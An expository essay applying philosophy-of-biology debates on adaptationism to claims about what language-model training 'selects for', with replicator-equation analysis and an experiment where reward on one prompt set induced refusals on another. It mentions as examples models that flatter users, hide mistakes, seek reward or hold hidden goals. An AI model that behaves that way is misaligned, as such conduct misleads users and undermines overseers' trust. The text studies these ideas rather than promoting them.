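# Three kinds of adaptationism in arguments about what AI training selects for

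## How selection works in evolution and in training

Adaptationism is a family of views in biology and its philosophy about how much natural selection matters compared with other causes of evolutionary change. The term is a few decades old, but the argument behind it goes back to the nineteenth century. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, now make similar claims when they write that training "selects for" helpfulness, reward-seeking (acting in order to score well in training), or hidden goals. They can mean that selection determines most outcomes, that it explains the outcomes most worth explaining, or just that "what did training select for?" is a good first question. Telling these meanings apart requires some understanding of how selection works in organisms and in the training of neural networks.

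### Natural selection and its rivals

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes a summary of natural selection that the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. A population evolves when its individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. If finches with long beaks raise more chicks than finches with short ones, and chicks inherit their parents' beak length, then long beaks become more common with each generation, even though nobody is choosing them. Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it spread because it helped its earlier bearers reproduce. A trait that is useful today but spread for some other reason does not count.

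Traits can also spread through drift, which is change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Adaptationism* attributes drift to populations being finite. If a storm kills four of the ten finches on an island, the share with long beaks may jump even if beak length had no effect on which birds survived. Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, controversial since 1968, holds that mutation and drift account for most of the genetic variation biologists observe at the molecular level.

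Constraint is a limit on which variants can arise. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins (2006), in *Adaptationism*, point out that an adult form of very high fitness makes no difference to evolution if the species' embryos cannot feasibly develop into it. Arthur illustrates constraint with a word game in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, four changes are enough. If every intermediate step has to be an English word, far fewer routes are open. One of them runs through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL and takes five changes. For some pairs of words, there may be no route.

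Some traits are byproducts, meaning they exist because they come along with something else. Bones are white because of the minerals that make them hard, and presumably no ancestor left more offspring because its bones were white.

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of neglecting these other factors. Their opening example is St Mark's in Venice. A dome that rests on rounded arches necessarily leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the spaces were made for them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists routinely made the same kind of mistake by breaking an organism into separate traits, telling an adaptive story about each one, and stopping work when a story fitted the available data reasonably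 well. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins call the first of these habits atomism. The stories are called "just so stories", after Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots.

The paper annoyed many people, and some biologists replied that it attacked a caricature. John Maynard Smith, who did much to develop the mathematical study of optimal traits, pointed out that any such study has to begin by listing the alternatives it will compare, and that this list already states the constraints. He granted that his colleagues had not always thought hard enough about what to include. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he had never meant to deny natural selection, "which obviously happens", only the idea that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. On Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins's account, neither side won. Most evolutionary biologists still give selection a privileged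 place in their explanations but no longer rely on it alone, and many now test statistically whether selection acted on a given gene before they say that it did.

### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober made the idea of a byproduct more precise using his young son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder divided by discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the toy lets only the smallest reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green and no others are, only green balls reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls, since they are the ones that ended up there, but selection *for* small size, since that property got them through.

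We can tell the two apart by asking what would have happened to a different ball. A large green ball would have stuck near the top, and a small red one would have dropped to the bottom.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later denied that biology could use the distinction. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they argued that when two traits always occur together in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010) rejects this argument in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, and the toy suggests why he is right. The holes sort balls by width and would do so whatever colors the balls had. A perfect correlation between size and color only limits the evidence. Someone who sees only which balls arrived cannot tell whether size or color got them there, and has to examine the holes or try a ball with a new combination of the two.

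### Training a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The output goes on to further neurons. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, describe the usual way of setting the weights, which is gradient descent. The weights begin as small random numbers. A cost function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired output. For each weight, the training program works out the slope of the cost, that is, how much the cost would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

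new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the cost

Gradient descent repeats this step many times. In practice, it computes each slope from a random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain the network to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is high when the network gave little probability to what actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in many different ways. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, using the same method.

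Reinforcement learning, by contrast, does not require an example of the right answer. The model draws an answer at random from its policy, the rule stored in its weights that assigns each possible output a probability. A grader (a program, a person or another model) gives the answer a number, called the reward. The update then raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers the probability of those that scored below. An answer that the model never produces earns no reward, good or bad, which is the first sign of a similarity between reinforcement learning and the finches.

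### The replicator equation

The resemblance is exact in a small enough case. Suppose that on some type of task a model does either A or B, which earn average rewards rA and rB. Let p be the probability of A, and let the policy be a table with one adjustable score for each behavior. Softmax, the standard way to convert scores to probabilities, makes the log odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to A's score minus B's score.

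Training moves each score along its slope to improve the average reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the slope for policies of this kind. It is the behavior's current probability multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. The slope is p(1 − p)(rA − rB) for A and −p(1 − p)(rA − rB) for B.

There are two common ways to take the step. The ordinary policy gradient changes the scores in proportion to these slopes. The natural policy gradient corrects for the fact that the same change in a score can alter the probabilities a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the policy stands, and so it measures the size of a step by its effect on the probabilities. In the two-behavior table the correction cancels the factor p(1 − p). The gap between the scores then grows at the constant rate rA − rB, and the probability obeys

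dp/dt = p(1 − p)(rA − rB)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. Arthur uses the same formula for his finches, with p as the share of long beaks and the fitness advantage s in place of the reward advantage rA − rB. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) covers the general case of a table with any number of actions. It also gives a version in discrete steps, in which each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

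Because the log-odds of A rise at a steady rate, it is easy to calculate how long a rare behavior takes to become as common as its alternative. Suppose A starts at p = 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, with a reward advantage of 0.1. Its log-odds start at −6.9 and rise by 0.1 per unit of time, so A becomes as common as B after about 69 units. With an advantage of 0.01, this takes about 691 units. If p is exactly 0, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and A never appears, however large its reward advantage would have been, so constraint alone determines the outcome.

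The ordinary gradient keeps the factor that the natural gradient cancels, so p changes at 2p(1 − p) times the replicator's rate. At p = 0.001, this is about one five-hundredth of the replicator's rate. The factor grows as A becomes more common, so the full delay is less extreme than the first step suggests, but solving the two equations shows that it is still very large.

| Starting probability of A | Reward advantage | Time to even odds, natural gradient | Time to even odds, ordinary gradient |
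|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 69 | 5,064 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 691 | 50,641 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 138 | about 5 million |
| 0 | any | never | never |

The units depend on the learning rate, so only the pattern down each column matters. A behavior that is a thousand times rarer takes twice as long to catch up under the natural gradient and about a thousand times as long under the ordinary gradient. Developers mostly train large models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight using that weight's recent slopes. Neither column describes these optimizers exactly.

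*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves another peculiarity of the ordinary gradient for a policy that mixes several fixed components. If some components tie for the highest reward while others do worse, the tied component that began with the most weight increases its lead over the other tied ones. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between tied behaviors stays constant.

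### Training with a penalty

If training continues, either version pushes the probability of the better behavior towards 1. Developers often prevent this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a strength β. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the outputs the new policy produces.

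It is not hard to find where training should then come to rest. The benefit of moving a little more probability onto a behavior is its reward minus β times the logarithm of how far its probability has already risen, minus a constant that is the same for every behavior. At the optimum this benefit must be equal for A and B, or shifting probability between them would still bring a gain. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

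final odds = starting odds × exp((rA − rB)/β)

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) gives the same kind of slope, reward minus a multiple of the log-probability, for the special case where the reference policy assigns every action the same probability.

If A again starts at 0.001 and the advantage and β are both 0.1, the odds of A grow by a factor of 2.7, which leaves A at about 0.27 percent. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and A ends at 96 percent. Reducing the advantage to 0.01 as well brings A back to 0.27 percent. The result depends only on the ratio of advantage to penalty and on where the model started. The penalized optimum is exactly the point that the unpenalized natural gradient passes at time 1/β, so this kind of penalty has the same effect as stopping early.

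This is Bayes' rule, with the starting odds as the prior and the exponential as the weight of the evidence. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that Bayesian updating and selection on frequencies use the same arithmetic, with likelihood in place of fitness.

### What the toy leaves out

The equations describe expected rewards, whereas real training draws samples. If A has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 1,000 answers contains no A about 37 percent of the time, and the update then uses no information about A's reward. This sampling effect is the counterpart of genetic drift. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives the motion of a natural-gradient learner with noisy rewards and finds the replicator term plus random terms. The replicator term is proportional to the learning rate and the random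 terms are proportional to its square, so smaller steps reduce the effect of chance, much as a larger population does in biology.

More seriously, the table gives each behavior its own score, while in a neural network all the scores come from the same weights. An update that makes A more likely on one prompt also changes what the model does on other prompts, including behaviors that nobody sampled or graded. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about atomism applies here with some force, because a network's behaviors are not separate items, each with its own reward history. "Never" in the last row of the table is also too strong for a real model. Softmax gives no output a probability of exactly zero, and training on something else can make a rare behavior likely enough to show up in samples. Shared weights can also limit a behavior that reward favors or promote one that it doesn't.

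Even so, the toy model is close to accurate for some networks. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately made one by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts in which one of two characters answers a multiple-choice question. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses when the label is B. "Bob" does the reverse. The fine-tuned model spoke as each of them about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A prompts alone, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on B prompts, which contained the same questions, fell from 0.40 to zero.

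Barzdukas and colleagues do not use Sober's terms, but the terms fit their result well. There was selection for correct answers on A, and with it selection of the name Alice and of refusals on B. When they scaled the design up to twenty characters, each answering on three of six labels, reward again selected the one that answered on all three training labels.

Because these models were built to be mixtures, they show that reward can re-weight whole policies, but not how often it does. In one variation, the policies no longer behaved entirely as units. The character that answered on A reasoned in English, and the one that answered on B reasoned in Chinese. After training on B, the model always reasoned in Chinese on B prompts, but on A prompts it sometimes returned to English and occasionally answered correctly. The network had learned something less strict than the simple mixture, in which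 each character has the same weight on every prompt.

### Is gradient descent selection at all?

The discussion so far has been about reward and behavior. Whether gradient descent on weights should be called "selection" is a separate question, and people who have thought about it disagree.

Arthur says that training a single network can count as cumulative selection, which he defines by three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones. No population is necessary. His model is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters and a target phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need around 10^25 years to hit the phrase, but someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs about ten minutes. In his view, a network under stochastic gradient descent meets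 the conditions because random batches make its weights vary, steps shrink near an optimum so that good states last longer, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. He anticipates the objection that the variation is not random, since the gradient steers it, and answers that selective breeding also steers variation and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. He adds that he includes the network example mostly to stimulate ideas.

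The breeding comparison looks weak. A breeder chooses among puppies that have already been born, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would improve the network and makes it. Gradient descent also doesn't need randomness. A program that computed each slope from the whole dataset, rather than from random batches, would fail Arthur's first condition but train much the same network.

Erden and Faltings, in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), accept part of the comparison. They think the random starting weights can be viewed as a large pool of variation, and gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies the useful patterns and shrinks the others. But they argue that the process uses this pool only once. It can't generate fresh variation on top of what the network has already learned, because a gradient in a new direction acts on the whole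 network and disrupts the old patterns. They think this is why networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks.

If they are right, gradient descent does not count as cumulative selection by Arthur's own standard. He excludes any process that only filters a fixed stock, and his example is Sober's toy, a cylinder with a series of finer and finer grids.

The other difficulty is that a training run has a single set of weights, while Sober and others, as Arthur notes, define natural selection as a process that happens to populations. Frank's work is the most directly relevant here. He starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the individuals themselves. From it he derives a general form for learning rules, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where the force f is the slope of performance,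 the matrix M rescales the step in each direction, b collects biases such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Natural selection, Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent and Adam all fit this form. As a population narrows to a single point, its regression slopes become the gradients used in machine learning.

Frank says this is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show that training is a kind of evolution, but it does show where the two differ. In a population, M is the covariance of its members' traits, so selection cannot move the population in a direction in which its members do not vary. In a learning algorithm, the designer chooses M. Plain gradient descent uses the same M everywhere and will move the weights in a direction where no variant already exists.

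Arthur looks for selection among the weights, as do Erden and Faltings. The case for selection is stronger among a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the different answers a policy may give to the same prompt form a pool of variants, and sampling draws new ones at every step. The factor p(1 − p) in the replicator equation is the variance of that pool, which makes the equation a direct instance of Frank's population form. Pretraining has no such pool. Its update raises the probability of whatever word the text contained, and does so strongly even when the model had given that word almost no chance, so rarity does not hold a word back as it holds back a behavior under reward. The language of selection is therefore close to literal in claims that reward made an existing behavior more common, but much looser in claims about what training built inside the network.

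## The three claims, in biology and restated for gradient descent

"Training selects for reward-seeking" has three meanings that need separating, even where "selection" is a fair word for what training does. Godfrey-Smith (2001) separated the corresponding claims about evolution in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, calling them empirical, explanatory and methodological adaptationism. He argued that evidence against one is often no evidence against the others. He wrote only about organisms, so the counterparts for neural networks below extend his scheme. Alignment researchers seldom use his terms.

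### The definitions

Empirical adaptationism is a claim about how the living world works. Godfrey-Smith defines it as the view that natural selection is "a powerful and ubiquitous force" and that the variation it works on has few constraints, "except general and obvious ones". On this view, biologists can largely predict and explain what evolves by looking only at selection, and no other factor in evolution has as much causal importance.

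The counterpart for training is that we can predict a model's traits from the training objective alone about as well as we can by also using everything else we know, including the architecture, the pretraining text, the initial weights, the order of the examples and the accidents of sampling. If this is true, someone who knows only how a developer rewards a coding assistant can predict whether it will flatter users or hide its mistakes, and further facts will hardly improve the prediction.

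Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms and their fit to their surroundings are "the big questions, the amazing facts in biology", and that explaining them is the core task of evolutionary theory. On this view, selection is "the big answer", which makes it more important than any other factor. The claim could be true even if selection were rare, heavily constrained and feeble most of the time, as long as it explains eyes and wings. Godfrey-Smith mostly discusses a strong version, which says that nothing else in nature could explain them.

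The counterpart for gradient descent is that competent, goal-directed performance is what most needs explaining about a trained network, and that only optimization explains it. Someone who believes this can still attribute the rest of the network's behavior, such as its recurring phrases or odd mistakes, to chance.

Methodological adaptationism is the recommendation that biologists approach living things by looking for "features of adaptation and good design", whether or not they find any. It makes no claim about nature. Applied to training, it is the recommendation that researchers first ask what reward a trait earned. For example, a researcher who notices that a chatbot apologizes too much would begin by checking whether graders gave apologetic answers higher scores. Even if the graders did not, this check may have been the quickest way to find out.

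The word "objective" in the empirical counterpart is ambiguous because language models go through several stages of training. Suppose an assistant writes politely because its pretraining text was polite, and its later reward did not depend on politeness. If the objective is only the reward, the politeness is evidence against the empirical claim, but if the objective includes the pretraining loss, which is computed on that text, it is evidence for the claim. Someone who switches between these readings can use the same evidence to support either side. For claims about reinforcement learning, it is clearer to treat the pretrained model as the starting point and count only the reward as selection. The rest of this section does so unless it mentions pretraining.

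### Holding one claim without the others

Godfrey-Smith thinks a person could coherently accept or reject the three claims in any combination. His main example is Richard Dawkins. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins argues at length that apparent design is biology's special problem and that selection solves it, but he is not alarmed by Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that selection does not explain most molecular variation. If Kimura is right, biologists gain a reliable molecular clock, and Dawkins's argument still stands, because nobody on either side thinks neutral changes built the eye. Selection might explain only 1 percent of molecular change, but in Godfrey-Smith's paraphrase of this attitude, "this is the 1% that counts". Dawkins himself wrote that non-adaptive theories may well be important, but "only in the boring parts of evolution".

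Godfrey-Smith offers this reading as a conjecture, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on adaptationism lists an earlier book by Dawkins among works that endorse all three claims. Both readings may be fair, since Dawkins is not consistent. Godfrey-Smith points out that Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett sometimes move from "selection explains what matters" to the much bolder claim that design is everywhere, even where nobody can see it yet. That move makes objections about drift and constraint relevant again, and Godfrey-Smith has some sympathy with Lewontin's exasperation at Dawkins for ignoring them.

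It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. It is plausible that only optimization could have produced a model's skill at programming, but it does not follow that optimization also produced the model's attitude to the people who supervise it. That attitude could be left over from pretraining text, or it could be a byproduct of the skill.

The reverse combination is also possible. A biologist might think selection determines nearly everything and still deny that apparent design is the most important thing to explain, perhaps because they think no single question is most important, or that the diversity of species or the shape of the evolutionary tree matters more. Similarly, an engineer could find that reward predicts almost every trait of a model and have no view about which traits deserve attention.

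Godfrey-Smith suggests that G. C. Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, "perhaps" accepted the empirical claim but not the methodological one. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) champions explanations by selection, but calls adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only where they need it. His chief targets were biologists who too readily explained traits as good for the group. A researcher who took a similar view of AI training might believe that reward explains most of what models do, but would still check whether a model behaved the same way before reinforcement learning. This is easy to check because developers normally keep the earlier model.

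One can also recommend the method without believing the empirical claim. If constraints are hard to observe directly, a biologist can work out the optimal trait first and then measure how far the real one falls short, since the shortfall may indicate what the constraints are. The equivalent in training is to calculate the best possible score on a task and ask why the model scored lower. Perhaps it never tried the best strategy, or the network was too small to carry it out.

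The three claims are logically independent, but they can still support each other. Someone who thinks selection explains most traits, and who likes to start with the most likely hypothesis, has some reason to look for adaptations first. If that method kept succeeding, its success would be some evidence that selection is powerful. But Godfrey-Smith finds it hard to see any argument from the empirical claim to the explanatory one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, most adaptationists hold all three claims, although many biologists accept the explanatory and methodological claims and explicitly reject the empirical one.

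### Testing selection-only models

Biologists can test the empirical claim fairly directly. Orzack and Sober made the best-known proposal for doing so in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994). They take one trait at a time and ask how strong a statement about selection the data support. The weakest is that selection played some role in the trait's evolution. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is sufficient to explain the trait and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning fitter than the alternatives in that population.

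Selection can play a role without being important. Suppose one version of a gene gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s of one in a thousand. The importance of selection then depends on 2Ns, where N is the effective size of the population. If N is 20, 2Ns is 0.04, and a biologist who ignores selection will predict the outcome just as well. But if N is 100,000, 2Ns is 200, and ignoring selection would be a serious mistake.

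Selection can also be important without being sufficient. In some cases the fittest animals carry one copy of each of two gene versions. Their offspring often inherit two copies of the same version, so the fittest type can never take over the whole population, however strongly selection favors it.

Orzack and Sober test whether selection is sufficient to explain a trait by building a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and most constraints. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the model's numerical predictions fit the observations so well that adding those factors back could not significantly improve them. Adaptationism as a general thesis is true if most traits above the molecular level pass this test and are locally optimal.

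They insist on numerical predictions because getting only the direction right is too easy. *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the volume that contains Godfrey-Smith's chapter, gives an example. When brothers compete with each other for mates, selection favors mothers who produce more daughters than sons. Fig wasps do produce more daughters, but the size of the surplus seldom matches the model. The prediction that reward favors longer answers is similarly loose unless it specifies how much longer.

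The fit must also hold for individuals. Suppose a model predicts that each animal will do A 60 percent of the time. If 60 percent of animals always do A and the rest never do, the population average is right but no animal behaves as predicted, and something other than selection must explain which animals do A. The same problem arises with repeated training runs. If six runs out of ten produce a model that always flatters and four produce one that never does, a reward-only theory that predicts flattery in 60 percent of answers is right about the average but wrong about every model a developer could release.

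According to Godfrey-Smith, Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in *Testing adaptationism* (1996) that the test favors selection, because a selection-only model wins whenever it fits, even if a model built entirely on some other factor fits equally well. Orzack and Sober had mentioned a case in which a neutral model and a selective one predict exactly the same distribution, and said that such ties call for more data. But Godfrey-Smith agrees that Orzack and Sober's main statement of the test doesn't cover ties.

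He fixes this by comparing models of similar complexity. A biologist with a fixed number of parameters might predict better by using them all to describe selection in detail, or by using some or all of them for drift, development or ancestry. The empirical claim is correct if, in most cases, the selection-based model fits better than any rival of the same complexity. Matching complexity also removes an opposite bias against selection-only models, because a model that adds further factors to selection will usually fit the data better just by being more flexible.

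An invented training example shows the difference. A developer measures three behaviors of a model before and after reinforcement learning with a penalty, so the final odds of each behavior are its starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on reward. Two simpler predictions each use only one number per behavior. The reward-only prediction treats all the starting odds as even, and the start-only prediction assumes that training changes nothing.

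| Behavior | Starting odds | Factor from reward | Actual final frequency | Reward-only prediction | Start-only prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its steps | 20 to 1 | 20 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Runs tests before answering | 1 to 10 | 200 | 95% | 99.5% | 9% |
| Apologizes for errors | 50 to 1 | 1/5 | 91% | 17% | 98% |

Suppose a prediction within ten percentage points counts as a success. The reward-only and start-only models then each succeed on two behaviors out of three, so the reward-only model's success rate is not by itself good evidence for the empirical claim. When the two are compared on each behavior, each predicts one better, and they tie on "explains its steps", where reward pushed the AI towards something it already did. A tie is no evidence that reward was responsible for the behavior. Such ties are probably common, since developers tend to start from models that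 already behave more or less as they want.

Godfrey-Smith describes another kind of test, which compares species. If a species is closely related to one neighbor but lives like another, and it more closely resembles the one that lives as it does, selection has outweighed ancestry. Convergent evolution provides striking examples. AI developers could set up such a comparison deliberately by giving two different pretrained models the same reward, and giving copies of one pretrained model different rewards. If models with the same reward end up more alike than models with the same origin, that supports the empirical claim for the traits the developers measured.

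Godfrey-Smith warns against choosing traits because they look like good candidates for adaptation, finding that selection explains them, and concluding that it explains traits in general. Developers could easily make this mistake, because the behaviors they measure best are often the ones they trained for. Even if they can predict a model's score on coding problems from its training reward, that is weak evidence that they could also predict its motives from the reward.

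### Evidence for the other two claims

Only part of explanatory adaptationism can be tested in the ordinary way. Whether selection can produce apparent design is a scientific question, and Godfrey-Smith assumes the standard Darwinian answer. But the claim that apparent design is the most important thing to explain may rest on what we care about, and no measurement of how much selection contributes to evolution could settle it.

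The training version of the claim divides in the same way. A network with random weights that could already write working programs would refute the idea that only optimization produces competence. But optimization need not be reinforcement learning. If pretraining built a skill and reward later only made the model use it more often, the skill fits the explanatory claim but doesn't support the idea that reward built anything.

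Godfrey-Smith accepts two kinds of support for methodological adaptationism. One is the empirical claim, if we have independent reason to believe it, and the other is the method's record of producing good results, which may not carry over to new conditions. He rejects the view that biologists have no choice but to use the method. Dennett has written that adaptationist thinking "is not optional", but Kant was equally sure that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws alone, and Darwin proved him wrong less than seventy years later.

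Someone could also accept the method only for certain traits. It might work well for studying how animals search for food but poorly for studying the layout of their bodies. In a language model, "what reward did it earn?" looks like a sensible first question about a skill that developers trained for weeks, but a less promising one about an odd turn of phrase.

### Causes that act together

In *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, Zhang (2022) doubts that anyone can test the empirical claim. The difficulty depends on whether the claim is that selection is usually the most important cause of a trait or usually the only important one.

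Calling one cause the "most important" requires ranking causes, and Zhang argues that causes often cannot be ranked when they act jointly. If two forces push a particle in the same direction, we can say how much each contributed to its acceleration. But suppose a gene has one helpful and one harmful effect, and spreads because the help outweighs the harm. The harmful trait spreads both because the gene links it to the helpful one and because selection favors the pair. There is no sensible way to say what percentage of the harmful trait is due to the link and what percentage to selection.

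Zhang's other cases involve drift. In a theory of Sewall Wright's, drift carries a small group of animals through a stretch of low fitness that selection would have kept it from crossing, and selection then takes the group up to a higher fitness peak on the other side. Drift may also eliminate the fittest of three variants while it is still rare, so that selection spreads the second best. Such losses must be common, because a new beneficial mutation's chance of surviving drift is only about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage is lost about 98 percent of the time.

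Similar cases occur in training. In the Alice and Bob experiment, refusals on one set of prompts spread because they occurred alongside correct answers on another, much as the harmful trait spreads with the helpful one. A winning strategy that doesn't appear in a sampled batch resembles the lost mutation, although softmax gives it some chance of appearing in a later one.

Zhang claims only that ranking is not always possible, and the invented table above shows a case where it is. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. For "runs tests before answering", the starting odds contribute −2.3 and reward contributes +5.3, for a total of 3.0, and the two contributions can be compared just as forces on a particle can. The comparison depends on treating even odds as the neutral starting point. It also fails when behaviors share weights, since the reward for one behavior may then spread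 another.

Orzack and Sober test the "only important cause" version, which doesn't require ranking causes. They suggested that 40 or 50 good studies might decide the matter, and that 45 passes out of 50, for example, would decide it in favor of adaptationism. Biologists had not carried out this project when Zhang wrote 28 years later. Zhang objects to adding up the results. One study might cover bacteria that evolved a new way of feeding within two decades, and another might cover deep-sea vision in the coelacanth, a fish whose eyes have been adapting for perhaps 200 million years. It isn't obvious that each should count as one. Biologists also can't draw a fair sample of traits, because they have no agreed list of traits to draw from.

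The sampling problem looks at least as bad for AI. A score on a math test, a habit of flattery and a hidden goal are all "traits" of a model, and researchers mostly study the ones they know how to measure. So a claim about what reward explains "in most cases" has no clear meaning until someone says which cases. The timescale problem is milder, because developers know when each stage of training began and can say which starting point they mean.

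Zhang also asks why anyone should want the overall answer, and compares having it to knowing the center of gravity of all the socks on Earth. That seems right for a biologist who wants to understand one trait and can study it directly. But a developer deciding whether to train a new model cannot study its traits directly, because the model does not exist yet. A record of how well reward had predicted specified traits in earlier models would help that developer, even if nobody could extend it to traits in general.

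### One kind of adaptationism, or seven

Other philosophers accept the distinctions but count the kinds differently. Tim Lewens counts seven, which Novick reviews in *One Kind of Adaptationism* before arguing that there is really only one. Lewens divides the empirical claim into pan-selectionism (selection is the most significant evolutionary force), good designism (evolution tends to produce well-designed organisms) and gradualism (adaptations always come from selection on small variations). He divides the methodological claim into two forms. The weaker is that biologists will reliably recognize adaptations only if they begin by assuming that every trait is one. The stronger is that they also need this assumption to identify the traits that aren't adaptations. He leaves the explanatory claim undivided. The seventh kind is epistemological optimism, the belief that biologists can gather good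 enough evidence to support hypotheses about what traits are for and where they came from.

Pan-selectionism can be true where good designism is false, because selection may pick the best of a poor set of variants. Similarly, reward could determine exactly which strategy a small network adopts, and the strategy could still be bad. Gradualism is nearly automatic for weights, because gradient descent changes them in small steps, but a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior. Optimism has better grounds in AI than in biology. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a species, but a developer with enough money can save the weights at every stage and repeat the training with a different reward.

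Novick raises a more serious objection to the whole scheme. She grants that the three claims are logically independent, but argues that the arguments for the empirical and methodological claims succeed only if one already assumes that adaptation is the central question in biology. Without that assumption, she thinks, the claims that can still be defended are too modest to count as adaptationism.

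Her argument depends on a point about "why" questions that she takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. "Why did trait T evolve?" is short for "Why did T evolve rather than something else?", and the answer depends on what the alternative is. The alternative might be another variant that was available in the population, or one that was not. A selection-only model compares the fitness of the available variants, so it can explain why T evolved rather than one of those, but not why T evolved rather than an unavailable variant, because whoever built the model left the unavailable ones out at the start.

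Selection may well explain each kind of limb and each kind of fin, but even a complete set of such explanations would not explain why there are many varieties of both and only one historical transition from fin to limb. Some biologists explain this clumping by the structure of the gene networks that control development. These networks are easy to change at the edges and hard to change at the core.

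Novick then presents the empirical adaptationist with a dilemma. If the claim is only that selection explains why T beat the available variants, a structuralist, a biologist mainly interested in how development shapes the possible forms, can accept it. If the claim is that selection thereby explains T itself, the adaptationist has decided that why T beat the available variants is the question that matters, which is explanatory adaptationism. She treats the methodological claim in the same way. Asking "What was it selected for?" may be the best way to find adaptations, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution only if finding adaptations is the main goal.

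### Her two questions in training

Novick does not discuss AI, but her questions also apply easily to reinforcement learning. We can ask why the trained model does T rather than other things it already did sometimes. Differences in reward, together with the starting odds of each behavior, explain much of this. We can also ask why it does T rather than things it never did. Reward differences can't explain that, because a behavior the model never produced never received a score.

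She notes that some variants are unavailable because they happen not to appear, and others because the organism cannot generate them. Similarly, a network may produce a behavior too rarely for it to appear in any sample, or it may be unable to compute the behavior at all. A developer can fix rarity by sampling more or by fine-tuning on a few examples, but has to replace a network that cannot compute the behavior.

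Rarity also makes availability a matter of degree, because whether a rare behavior is available in a training run depends on how many answers the developer samples. If a behavior's probability stays at one in a million, a developer who samples 1,000 answers has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it, while one who samples ten million will almost certainly see it. Rarity is not an obstacle of this kind in pretraining, where availability depends on which solutions the weights can represent and which of those gradient descent can reach.

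### How much of the split survives

Novick admits that her argument has the form of a "No True Scotsman", since she grants that modest empirical and methodological claims exist but denies that they are true kinds of adaptationism. She replies that the word should help us understand the historical debates, in which adaptationists were arguing with bold rivals over what biology is about. She may be right about that history, but people who want to predict what an AI system will do have little reason to care who deserves the label, and a modest claim is sometimes all they need. If a model already flatters users in 30 percent of its answers, and graders prefer flattery, it is useful to know that flattery will increase, and we can predict this without believing that reward is the central topic in the study of neural networks.

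Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes two uses of optimality models. In the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on an outcome. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model accurately represents selection's influence. Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use. A calculation of which behavior earns more reward can likewise describe reward's contribution well without predicting how the finished model will behave.

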